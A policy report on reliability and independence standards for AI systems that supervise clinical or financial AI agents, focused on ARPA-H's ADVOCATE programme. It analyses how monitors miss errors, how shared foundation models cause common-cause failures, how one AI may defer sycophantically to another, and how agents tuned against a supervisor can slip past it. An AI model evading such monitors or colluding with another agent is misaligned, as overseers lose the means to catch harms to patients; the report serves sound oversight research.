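# Reliability and independence standards for AI systems that supervise other AI systems in regulated decisions

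## What a supervisory AI is and the terms used to judge one

A supervisory AI is an AI system that checks, flags, blocks or audits the outputs of another AI system. In a hypothetical case, a woman with heart failure tells a phone app that her ankles have swollen. An AI agent, meaning a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, reads her message, her health record and the readings from her bathroom scale. It proposes doubling the dose of her diuretic, the drug that clears excess fluid from the body. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, a second AI reviews the same information and can let the change through, hold it for a clinician, or shut the agent down. In January 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, invited teams to build such a pair in a programme called ADVOCATE.

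The agent that proposes the dose is the monitored system. Its proposal is a regulated decision, meaning a decision about a person or firm to which law or a regulator attaches specific duties. A bank's refusal of a loan is another. Anyone who wants to rely on the second AI needs to know how often it goes wrong and whether it would go wrong on the same cases as the monitored system. The terms for describing these properties come from medicine, measurement theory, engineering and auditing.

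### A gate, a monitor or an audit

The AI in the example is a gate, which means it can block a proposed action before it is carried out. Only a gate can stop the first harmful prescription. But it has to decide quickly, with the information available at the time, and it covers only the actions that pass through it. A gate that examines one case at a time will also let through harms that build up over many decisions, such as a slow drift towards refusing loan applicants from one district, where no single refusal looks odd. Holding an action can also cause harm. A patient whose diuretic is held overnight for a clinician to review may be in hospital by morning, which is presumably why ARPA-H wants its supervisory agent to weigh the risk of inaction along with the risk of action.

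A monitor runs alongside another AI system and watches its inputs and outputs without having to approve each one. It can detect a sudden jump in dose increases, or a run of patients unlike any in the system's training data, and then pause the system. By then, some of the bad decisions have usually taken effect. How much harm a monitor prevents therefore depends on how quickly it detects a problem relative to how quickly the harm occurs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes this point about human supervisors, who cannot intervene in a system as fast as a car's fuel injection. AI monitors react faster than people but have the same limitation.

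Stopping a system can also do damage. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology firms and universities. Some of them worried that using a kill switch on one faulty system might hold up payments across the financial system.

An audit reviews decisions that have already taken effect, so it cannot prevent them, but some can still be reversed. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that spots a fraudulent payment late but in time to reverse it. A lender can likewise reopen a refused application, but a tablet cannot be taken back once a patient has swallowed it. An audit allows more time than a gate, can cover thousands of cases at once, and can often take into account what happened next. Its findings can also prevent later failures by prompting repairs or giving managers a reason to be careful.

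Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures that prevent failures and "oversight" for those that detect or remedy them, or create incentives to avoid future ones. Their timeline covers a system's life from design through operation to review, whereas gate, monitor and audit describe a checker's position relative to a single action. One product can fill more than one of these positions. For example, ARPA-H's supervisory agent would route individual outputs, watch for declining clinical reasoning and keep logs for later inspection.

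The boundary of a system is also partly a matter of choice. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a quality inspector at the end, which managers can document as two systems or as one system that includes the inspector. For a pair of AIs, this choice affects what evidence is collected. A hospital that treats the pair as one system will measure how many bad prescriptions the pair lets through. To learn whether the checker contributes anything, the hospital also has to measure the checker separately.

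All three positions differ from a regulator's own use of AI to inspect firms. For example, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is exploring an AI "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, according to its *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*.

### Counting the errors

Each output of the monitored system is either correct or an error, and the supervisory AI either flags it or passes it. An error it passes is a miss, and a correct output it flags is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of errors it flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs it passes.

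Neither figure tells a clinician what to make of a flag. For that one needs the base rate, which is the share of the monitored system's outputs that are in fact errors. The three figures together give the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are real errors:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the proportion of all outputs that are errors and get flagged, and the denominator adds the false alarms to it. Suppose a supervisory AI has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and checks 10,000 proposed prescription changes. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any checker with the same sensitivity and specificity.

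| Base rate | Real errors | Errors flagged | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 82% |

The checker is the same in every row. When one prescription change in a hundred is wrong, more than five flags in six are false, and a busy clinician may well start dismissing them. So when the monitored system makes fewer errors, a larger share of an unchanged supervisor's flags are false. A developer who tested this checker on a set in which half the cases were errors would report a positive predictive value of 95 per cent, which would be a poor guide to its performance on a ward where errors are rare.

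Overall accuracy is even more misleading. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a checker that never flags anything is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with just under 95 per cent for the checker in the table.

Designers can usually reduce missed errors by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Many checkers produce a score and flag whatever falls above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on the consequences of each mistake, which vary with the checker's position. For example, a false alarm in an audit wastes an hour of a reviewer's time, while one at a gate delays a patient's treatment.

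### Where the right answer comes from

Calculating any of these figures requires someone to decide first which outputs were errors. This decision is called the reference judgement, and it is often the weakest part of an evaluation.

Sensitivity is harder to measure in practice than positive predictive value. Reviewers can work out the positive predictive value by examining only the flagged cases, but the misses that lower sensitivity are among the outputs that the supervisory AI passed and nobody rechecked. In the top row of the table, there were ten misses among 9,415 passed outputs. A team that rechecked a random 500 of those would more likely than not find no misses, and might wrongly conclude that there were none.

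The other part is disagreement about what was right. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) describe a favourable case, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the back of the eye. The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible marks, and a 2016 evaluation by Gulshan and colleagues found high sensitivity and specificity against a reference standard from ophthalmologists. Even so, Mukundan and colleagues list disagreement among the image graders as something that still needs to be assessed.

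A change of heart medication is further from the ideal. One cardiologist might double the diuretic tonight while another waits for a blood test. The patient's outcome may not settle who was right, because sound and careless decisions can each turn out well or badly. Asking several experts helps up to a point, but Mukundan and colleagues observe that indicators may agree only because they share the same institutional bias.

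Using existing records instead of expert judgement brings its own problems. A record may be inaccurate, or it may accurately measure something else, as when arrest data reflect where police patrol as well as who offends. It may also leave people out, since employers see the job performance mainly of the people they hired. A gate creates the same kind of gap even when it works as intended. Nobody learns whether a prescription change it blocked would have done harm, or whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Some of the evidence needed to identify a gate's false alarms therefore cannot be collected.

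### Reliability, validity, verification and validation

In measurement, a checker is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it is given the same case. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is that people can depend on it. Reliability in the narrower sense is easy to test because the test requires no reference judgement. An evaluator submits one proposed prescription a hundred times, perhaps with the sentences in a different order, and counts how often the verdict changes.

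Validity means that the verdict is right. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. Validity requires reliability, because if a checker gives conflicting verdicts on the same case, at least one of them must be wrong.

Mukundan and colleagues divide validity into three questions: whether an output measures what people take it to measure, whether the study behind it supports the relationship claimed, and whether that support carries over to the people and setting at hand. In their example, a hiring system accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer who reads a low score as a lack of diligence goes beyond the evidence, since people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers. Similarly, a supervisory AI trained to predict which of the agent's proposals clinicians would override may do so very well, but this does not show that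 it detects danger, because clinicians also override safe proposals out of habit and approve bad ones when they are tired.

Verification is checking whether the developers built a system to its specification, and validation is checking whether the system is fit for its intended use. Suppose the specification requires the supervisory AI to flag every dose above the maximum in the national guideline. If testers submit 500 such doses and the system flags them all, it passes verification. But a dose well under that maximum may harm a frail patient with failing kidneys, and more verification would not reveal this problem because the gap is in the specification. Independent validation is testing by people who neither built the system nor gain from its approval.

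### Three senses of independence

That last definition concerns people and their interests, which is how auditors have traditionally understood independence. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that this is too narrow once the auditor may itself be an AI. They distinguish principal, substrate and evidence independence. This report calls the first two organisational and technical independence.

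Organisational independence means that those being checked do not appoint, pay or direct the checker. For example, a house surveyor hired by the seller has a reason to overlook damp.

Technical independence means that the supervisor and the system it checks share no model, training data, tools or data feed whose fault would mislead both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes two supposedly separate systems fail at the same time, as when a power cut stops two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket. Two AI systems might share a foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which developers build more specialised products. If the heart agent and its supervisor are both built on a model that has learned a wrong fact about a drug interaction, the agent will propose the dangerous combination and the supervisor will tend to approve it. Sensitivity therefore depends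 on the system being checked as well as the supervisor, and a supervisor that catches 90 per cent of one system's errors may catch far fewer of another's.

Evidence independence means that neither the monitored system nor its operator can alter the records the checker relies on without being noticed. For example, an inspector checking a lorry driver's hours can rely more on a sealed recorder in the cab than on the driver's own notebook, because the recorder is much harder to falsify. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the evidence in an audit of an AI agent usually consists of logs and self-reports that the agent, its provider or its host could have changed.

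A checker can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an outside auditor whom the hospital neither chose nor pays might still use an AI that is built on the same foundation model as the heart agent and that reads logs controlled by the agent's vendor.

### Human review, and who checks the checker

The older safeguard is a person who approves each output, and the law still relies on people. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. One argument against relying on human approval alone is that people review slowly and there are too few of them. ARPA-H reports that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and it wants to move beyond having clinicians approve every output. The other argument is that reviewers' attention lapses. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom, fading skills and slow detection among the ways human control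 fails, and they describe systems in which the person is there only to meet a formal requirement and the design gives no weight to their judgement.

Finance firms raise similar doubts. At roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026), participants from regulated firms said that AI agents put pressure on the idea of a "human in the loop", and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. These firms stand to save money if the rules on human review loosen, and the Bank reports their views without endorsing them. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy. In British finance, at least, the idea that AI agents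 will overwhelm human reviewers is still mostly a prediction.

Using an AI to replace a reviewer, or to filter what the reviewer sees, does not remove the need for review. The supervisory AI misses errors and raises false alarms, and someone has to count both. Adding a third AI to check the second would mean that someone has to check the third. Vendor assurances are not enough either, although in the same survey 81 per cent of firms relied on them and on contract terms for their most important third-party systems. Manheim and Homewood call for oversight of the oversight itself, including a review after deployment of which kinds of error were anticipated and which were not.

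In practice, a supervisory AI lets people examine a sample of decisions slowly instead of reviewing every one. When errors are rare, though, a random sample of a few hundred outputs that the supervisor passed may contain no missed errors. Testers can get round this by planting known errors in copies of real cases. With 200 planted errors, they could estimate a sensitivity (the share of errors caught) of around 90 per cent to within about four percentage points, but only for the kinds of mistake they thought to plant.

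## The US programme to build a supervisory agent for clinical AI

The heart agent and supervisor in the opening example come from ADVOCATE, an ARPA-H programme. The agency's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), issued on 13 January, sets out the supervisor's performance targets and its conditions for independence. On one ordinary reading, a supervisor could meet the main target without catching any errors, and two agents built on the same foundation model could meet the independence condition.

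### The agents, the hospitals and the evaluator

A clinician will prescribe the heart agent to a patient, much as they would a drug. The agent then talks to the patient, reads hospital records and signals from devices such as a bathroom scale, and adjusts medicines, appointments, diet and exercise. ARPA-H wants it to change some prescriptions without waiting for a clinician's approval. The January call covered people with heart failure or a past heart attack. Apadula, in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, writes that a later amendment narrowed the agent's work to heart failure. The amendment also made a high degree of automation a primary consideration in judging proposals for both agents.

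The supervisory agent must be disease-agnostic, meaning it should be able to check agents that treat other illnesses, including agents that other companies build later. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, calls it the harder of the two agents to build.

In September 2026 ARPA-H announced the winning teams. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, are building rival heart agents, and Stanford University alone is building the supervisor. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will supply patient records, clinicians and trial sites. The agency has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year, out of $62.7 million for the whole programme.

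The plan runs for 39 months. In the first year, Phase 1A, the teams build prototypes and an outside evaluator tests them on synthetic patients, which are invented cases and records. In the second year, Phase 1B, the teams connect the agents to hospital record systems, and the evaluator compares the heart agents with cardiologists, using real patients or people playing patients. ARPA-H can drop teams after each of these years. In the last 15 months, Phase 2, the hospitals randomly assign patients to a heart agent or usual care and compare the two groups' hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and other serious harms.

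Phase 2 will provide better evidence about the two agents together than about the supervisor alone. Patients in the agent group will have both, so a fall in admissions could mean that the supervisor caught many mistakes or that the heart agent made few. A third group with an unsupervised heart agent would separate the two explanations, but an ethics board would probably not allow it. Kaiser plans some deployments in shadow mode, where an agent works on real cases without acting on them. In those deployments, researchers could plant errors and count how many the supervisor catches without putting patients at risk.

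ARPA-H chose and pays the outside evaluator, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory's two studies start in months 9 and 21 and last two months each. ARPA-H also wants it to test edge cases, check on the teams' progress through virtual site visits, and help the hospitals develop the measures. The laboratory is building neither agent, so its studies should come much closer to independent validation than a vendor's own tests would. If the months are counted from the September awards, the first study will begin around June 2027, and until then the evidence about the supervisor consists mainly of plans.

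### How the supervisor works

The supervisor receives the message from the woman with swollen ankles and the heart agent's proposal to double her diuretic. It estimates how urgent her condition is, how likely the proposal is to be right, how uncertain the agent's reasoning is, and what could go wrong with or without the change. It then lets the change through or sends it to a clinician with a summary.

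The clinician's response is used to train both agents, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The supervisor also logs the heart agent's activity and prepares pooled, de-identified data for regulators. It can change the heart agent's settings directly through a communication protocol that the teams have to write together.

While making these individual decisions, the supervisor also monitors the heart agent's clinical reasoning for decline. ARPA-H wants it to respond to any decline, if necessary, by triggering "a hard-stop analysis with a transition to safe mode". The agency defines neither term. In safe mode, the heart agent might stop responding, answer questions without changing prescriptions, or hold every proposal for a clinician to review.

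Each version has its own dangers. Atman Health (2026) describes heart failure treatment as four classes of drug that clinicians introduce and increase over months, checking kidney function, other laboratory values and blood pressure at each step. If the agent stops halfway through, a patient may stay on a dose that was meant to be temporary. A hospital with 500 patients on the agent would need enough free clinicians to take over all 500 at once. A standard therefore has to specify which functions continue in safe mode, who learns of the change and how fast, and who may switch the agent back on.

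Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. The first is an outlier filter, which would presumably flag something like a tenfold jump in a dose. The second is a rule-based screen, which might catch two drugs that no patient should take together. The third is what ARPA-H calls a deep-research auditing agent, which investigates each claim and gives a verdict with reasons that people can inspect.

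Running the tests that need least computing first makes sense when thousands of outputs arrive every day, but the share of errors caught also depends on which outputs reach the auditing agent, and ARPA-H does not specify this in its short public description. If the auditing agent receives only outputs flagged by the first two stages, and those stages flag 90 per cent of serious errors, then an auditing agent that detects 95 per cent of the errors it receives would bring the pipeline's total to 85.5 per cent. Improving the last stage could not raise that total above 90 per cent. The errors missed early would be the plausible ones, such as a normal dose of a common drug for a patient whose old notes contain a reason not to prescribe it. Stanford could avoid this limit by also sending the auditing agent a share of the unflagged outputs, though this would require more computing.

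ARPA-H also wants the supervisor to respond in under three seconds in Phase 1A and under one second in Phase 1B. An agent that consults guidelines and reads through years of notes will probably need longer. If so, either the heart agent waits and the supervisor misses its target, or the heart agent goes ahead and the deepest check happens afterwards. In the second case, Stanford's first two stages are a gate and the third is a monitor or an audit.

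The rule-based stage may add less than it seems to, because two of the heart agents already contain rules. Updoc's agent checks every proposed action against approved protocols before carrying it out. Atman's agent leaves clinical decisions to a rules engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria, and uses a language model only to interpret records and talk to patients. If Stanford writes its rules from the same treatment guidelines, they will mostly allow whatever the agents' own rules allowed. Many of the remaining errors will come from applying sound rules to incorrect facts.

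### The targets

ARPA-H set these targets for the supervisor in the January call.

| Measure | Phase 1A | Phase 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent | over 85% | over 95% |
| Recognition of high-quality treatment recommendations | over 85% | over 95% |
| Quantification of hallucination rate | over 85% | over 95% |
| Determination of uncertainty of clinical inference | over 85% | over 95% |
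| Determination of clinical acuity and intervention risk | over 90% | over 97% |
| Evaluation of whether tasks go to the right member of the care team | over 90% | over 97% |
| Clinicians' acceptance score for the app (0–100) | over 80 | over 90 |
| Quality score for summaries sent to clinicians (0–100) | over 80 | over 95 |
| Response time | under 3 seconds | under 1 second |

A hallucination is a statement that a language model has made up. ARPA-H's table lists the first measure twice with the same figures, possibly where the drafters meant to put a different one.

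The percentages have no stated denominator. An evaluator could count whole outputs, patients, or the separate claims within an output, the level at which Stanford's system gives its reasons. The choice matters because a supervisor that judges single claims correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, will judge every claim in a ten-claim message correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

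ARPA-H also does not say who decides what the right answer was. It mentions manual review and "human clinical adjudicators", but does not give their number or qualifications, or say how to settle disagreements between them. It limits how many serious errors the heart agent may make, but does not define a serious error.

The biggest gap is that no line in the table plainly corresponds to sensitivity, the share of errors the supervisor catches, though catching errors is the main reason to have a supervisor. The line on intervention risk may cover part of this. Recognising high-quality recommendations sounds close to specificity.

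These gaps may be resolved before the first study, since ARPA-H has assigned the evaluator and the hospitals to develop the measures. The target figures appear unchanged. SamSearch's *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)* (2026), a repost of the official notice, lists the parts of the call that ARPA-H changed in two amendments in February, and the section with the targets is not among them.

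### Ten thousand outputs

The heart agents also have targets, including a serious error rate below 5 per cent in Phase 1A and below 3 per cent in Phase 1B. A heart agent at the Phase 1B limit would make 300 serious errors in 10,000 outputs. The table compares three hypothetical supervisors of such an agent, where accuracy means the share of outputs on which the supervisor's verdict is right.

| Supervisor | Errors flagged | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | Error rate implied by its flags |
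|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes everything | 0 | 300 | 0 | 97% | 50% | 0% |
| B: 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 285 | 15 | 485 | 95% | 95% | 7.7% |
| C: flags 300 correct outputs and no errors | 0 | 300 | 300 | 94% | 48% | 3% |

Supervisor A does nothing and is right 97 per cent of the time, so it meets the target of over 95 per cent. Supervisor B catches 19 of every 20 serious errors but narrowly fails, because its accuracy is exactly 95 per cent. Supervisor A would meet the Phase 1A target of 85 per cent even more easily, scoring 95 per cent if the serious error rate were 5 per cent.

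Supervisor B still creates a lot of work. It raises 770 flags, of which 285 (37 per cent) are real errors. If a clinician needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes about 64 hours. Its specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99.3 per cent for four in five flags to be real errors at the same sensitivity. But B cuts the number of serious errors that reach patients without review from 300 to 15, and many hospitals would consider that worth 64 hours of clinicians' time.

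The programme may instead score accuracy on a test set in which half the cases are errors, or by averaging sensitivity and specificity, which is equivalent. Supervisor A would then score 50 per cent and fail badly, B would score at the threshold, and the target would be demanding.

A third possibility is that "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent" refers to an overall estimate. The supervisor would report that the heart agent is wrong 3 per cent of the time, and the evaluator would check how close that was. This is the most natural reading of the target for quantifying the hallucination rate. But an overall estimate can be right even when every flag is wrong. Supervisor C flags 300 outputs that are all correct, and so gets exactly the true error rate. B's raw count of flags puts the rate at 7.7 per cent, though statisticians can get a good estimate from B's flags by correcting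 for its known error rates. A good overall estimate might be enough for a regulator who follows trends across many hospitals, but a gate has to be right about each prescription.

A standard for a supervisory AI therefore has to state sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the base rate in the test set and the base rate the hospital expects in use, so that anyone can work out what share of flags will be correct. It also has to define a serious error, say whether the unit is a claim or an output, and name who made the reference judgements. It has to give sensitivity for each main kind of error, because a supervisor that catches every double-booked appointment but misses every dangerous rise in potassium could still have a respectable average. It has to include the number of test cases as well, because a sensitivity of 95 per cent on 20 planted errors is weak evidence.

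A sensitivity target is especially important because other parts of the programme favour fewer flags. Each flag hands a decision back to a clinician, but ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells applicants that more automation is preferred for both agents. Clinicians will also score the supervisor's app for acceptability, and busy people rarely score software highly if it interrupts them. A team can respond by raising the threshold for a flag until the interruptions stop, and nobody may notice the extra misses for some time.

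### What ARPA-H means by technical independence

ARPA-H calls it essential that the supervisor's team develops and trains its model independently of the heart agent. It hopes this will prevent overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of general patterns, and limit "AI sycophancy", which here presumably means one AI going along with another. The agency let a single organisation bid for both agents, but only through separate, technically independent proposals. It considers an agent technically independent if it can work with a different partner's agent without modification.

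ARPA-H's test measures whether the parts are interchangeable, but interchangeable parts can still share faults. A supervisor and a heart agent built on the same foundation model could easily pass it if they used the common protocol. Technical independence, as this report uses the term, means ruling out shared faults, which is much harder.

Neither the January call nor the FAQ bars the two agents from sharing a foundation model. ARPA-H excludes proposals to develop a foundation model from scratch, so the developers of both agents have to start from an existing one, and only a few companies make the leading ones. The two amendments do not seem to have changed this, because the sections that SamSearch lists as revised do not include those on the supervisor's functions and training. One revision strengthens organisational independence by stopping hospitals that bid to run the trials from joining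 a bid for either agent in any capacity. However, the FAQ still allows individual clinicians from those hospitals to advise the agent teams as independent consultants if they disclose the conflict of interest.

Updoc's agent and Stanford's supervisor could run on the same foundation model. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA are supporting Updoc's work, but this does not establish which model its agent will use. ARPA-H's award notice names no foundation model for Stanford's supervisor. The agency could resolve this by publishing the name and version of the model behind each agent.

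The rules inside Atman's and Updoc's agents reduce the danger of an agent and its supervisor sharing a language model, but don't remove it. A language model reading a patient's record might miss an old note that a certain drug once raised her potassium to a dangerous level. Atman's rules engine would then find no reason to withhold the drug and would propose it with a clear explanation. A supervisor that relies on the same language model may well miss the same note.

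Shared data can also give both agents the same fault. Duke and Kaiser will supply records to train and tune both agents, and both will learn from clinicians' feedback. If the clinicians at those hospitals tend to raise doses too cautiously, both agents may learn to treat that caution as correct. The two agents may also share a live feed. If a patient's husband, who weighs three kilograms more than she does, steps on her scale, the heart agent would detect a sudden weight gain, which in heart failure usually means retained fluid. It would then propose more diuretic, and the supervisor would agree because it was using the same reading.

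Some of this sharing is unavoidable, because a supervisor cannot judge a dose without the patient's record or stop the heart agent without a connection to it. Beyond this minimum, ARPA-H wants the teams to pool data access and resources and to integrate their work into "one, multi-agent product", and it requires them to share technical knowledge as far as practicable.

Close cooperation of this kind can make a supervisor less useful even if nobody alters it. During months of joint development, the heart agent's engineers will see which proposals the supervisor flags and will fix them. Some fixes will remove real errors, and others will only make a proposal look acceptable. The remaining errors will tend to be ones the supervisor misses, so its sensitivity to errors in the finished agent may be well below its sensitivity to those in the first prototype. The evaluator can guard against this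 by testing the supervisor on the final version of each heart agent, with planted errors that neither team has seen.

The supervisor's evidence may also not be independent of the heart agent, because the call makes that agent's developers responsible for continuously supplying the supervisor with data. If the supervisor relied on the heart agent's own account of what the patient said, a misheard symptom would look like a fact. The supervisor will also be connected to the hospitals' record systems, so it should be able to check some facts for itself. ARPA-H does not require it to take patients' messages and device readings from the original source, as a stricter clause would.

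### One supervisor for three heart agents

ARPA-H planned to fund several teams and to eliminate the weaker ones after each of the first two years. This can work for the three heart agents, but only Stanford is building a supervisor, so the agency has no other team's supervisor to compare it with. If Stanford's supervisor falls short after the first year, the agency can allow more time, relax the target, find a new team, or continue without a supervisor, which it describes as having a "mission-critical role" in safety. None of these options is attractive, so everyone involved has a reason to interpret a vaguely worded target generously. Setting the definitions in writing before the first study would make that harder to do.

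A single supervisor also means that any blind spot in Stanford's design affects the monitoring of all three heart agents. ARPA-H hopes the product will become the industry's standard tool for monitoring clinical agents. If it does, hospitals across the country would miss the same errors.

The award lets the Johns Hopkins laboratory run a good experiment. It can test one supervisor on three differently built agents, plant the same errors in each agent's outputs, and report the supervisor's sensitivity for each one separately. If Stanford's system caught 95 per cent of the errors from two agents and 70 per cent from the third, researchers would have a reason to look for a weakness that it shares with the third. The gap might also have a simpler cause, such as the way the third agent words its proposals.

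ARPA-H strongly prefers an open-source supervisor, whose code anyone can read and run, but Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the agency does not require one. Publishing the code would let outside researchers look for blind spots, partly making up for the lack of a rival team. It would also let developers of clinical agents test their agents against the supervisor and adjust them until they pass, so the evaluator would still need to keep its test cases secret.

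### Qualification by the Food and Drug Administration

The heart agent needs marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. This authorisation lets a company sell a particular device for a particular medical use once the FDA accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. The supervisor's team must instead aim to have the supervisor qualified by the FDA as a Medical Device Development Tool, and ARPA-H excluded any proposal that did not include this aim.

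A development tool in this sense is something companies use to develop or assess medical devices, such as a symptom questionnaire or a laboratory model of a blood vessel. The FDA reviews the evidence that the tool measures what its makers claim, and then qualifies it for a stated purpose, called the context of use. Within that context, device makers can expect the FDA to accept the tool without asking them to prove again that it works. Qualification does not give anyone permission to use the tool in treating patients.

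Part of the supervisor's work fits this scheme well. A company with a new clinical agent could run 10,000 of the agent's past outputs through a qualified supervisor and include the error counts in its FDA application. Applying for qualification might also fill some gaps in ARPA-H's targets, because Stanford would have to state precisely what the supervisor measures and how well.

Qualification as a development tool is a poor fit for the supervisor's role in live care, where it decides whether a prescription change goes ahead without a clinician and can push the heart agent into safe mode. A wrong decision can delay a drug that the patient needs or let a harmful dose through. Software that takes part in treatment in this way looks like a medical device in its own right, and qualification would not authorise that use. In its January launch notice, ARPA-H gave FDA authorisation as the goal for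 both technologies. The September award notice gives the heart agents' developers 24 months to submit an application but mentions no deadline for the supervisor.

During the trials, an Investigational Device Exemption, which allows researchers to use an unauthorised device on patients in a study, could cover both the supervisor and the heart agent. Afterwards, a company could include the supervisor in the application for its heart agent, and the FDA would assess the two as one system. But that would tie the supervisor to one company's product, and ARPA-H wants it to work with any company's. Stanford or a commercial partner could instead seek separate marketing authorisation for the supervisor's live functions and keep the qualification for its measuring functions.

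Continuous learning would also complicate any of these routes. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to adapt to new guidelines and learn from clinicians' feedback. But the FDA would be qualifying the version from a particular date, and a year of updates could raise or lower its sensitivity. Stanford would need to agree with the FDA in advance on which changes require retesting.

The FDA's contributions to the programme's announcements do not settle these points. In ARPA-H's award notice, Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, says that getting the regulatory framework right will take close collaboration, and that efforts like ADVOCATE will be critical to thinking about continuous monitoring. He does not say how the agency would classify a supervisor. In November, Atman Health (2026) said that it aimed to make a submission within the programme's first 24 months through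 De Novo, the FDA's route for new kinds of device of low to moderate risk, but this plan covers only the heart agent.

Outside opinion is divided. The American Heart Association told Fierce Healthcare that it supports the programme, while John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, warned that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns. Jewett, in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns*, reports similar worries among some US health department officials, who think the government's wider push for medical AI is moving too fast for the evidence. For ADVOCATE, asking the FDA directly could settle part of the argument early. Section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a developer ask the agency in writing how it would classify a product, and ARPA-H already expects the heart agents' developers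 to do so. Stanford could ask the same question about a supervisor that blocks prescriptions.

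## AI checkers in medicine tested against clinicians

The first outside test of Stanford's supervisor is still months away, but researchers have already tested AI systems that do related work. They have compared AI graders with physicians, run an AI checker in the background at clinics in Nairobi, and tested a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals use. None of these systems decided whether another AI's order for a patient should go ahead, so their error rates cannot be assumed to apply to a system that does. The studies are more useful as a guide to testing such a system.

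### AI graders against physicians

Grading by physicians is slow and expensive, so researchers who test language models on medical questions often have a second language model, called an AI judge, grade the answers. OpenAI used an AI judge for HealthBench (2025), its test of how well models handle health questions, and compared the judge's grades with physicians' grades. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) cites that work as having established OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a strong grader. OpenAI built both the test and the grader, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

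*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) is a broader comparison by an academic team. The team pooled 9,217 scores from seven earlier studies, in which 11 physicians had graded answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The team then gave eight language models the same answers and scoring rules, and counted how often each model's score came close to the physicians'. The table shows the best of the three commercial models on each task.

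| Task | Physicians with each other | Best commercial model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published puzzle cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Writing consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Reasoning through "landmark" diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Choosing treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

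No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68 per cent, GPT-5 30 per cent and Claude 28 per cent. Claude was the harshest of the three on the puzzle cases and the most lenient on the emergency patients. A hospital that chose a judge for its results on one task could therefore get a judge that performs poorly on another. The team found no systematic tendency for judges to favour their own model's answers.

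Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, called PrecepTron, on between two and 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 46 to 61 per cent on the landmark cases and from 82 to 92 per cent on the puzzle cases. However, the team acknowledges that the model learns one panel's scoring preferences, including any leniency or bias.

AI judges do much better on tasks that are closer to reading than to judgement. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 judges picked out the diagnoses in a text and noted whether a model had changed its answer. Measured against one experienced clinician, every judge had a sensitivity of at least 96 per cent and a positive predictive value of at least 95 per cent. AI judges do worse at rating open-ended quality. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which Williams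 and colleagues compared five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, and even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. A supervisor of prescriptions must both find a note about kidney disease, which is reading, and decide whether a frail patient should have a higher dose anyway, which is judgement. Testers should therefore report results for the two skills separately.

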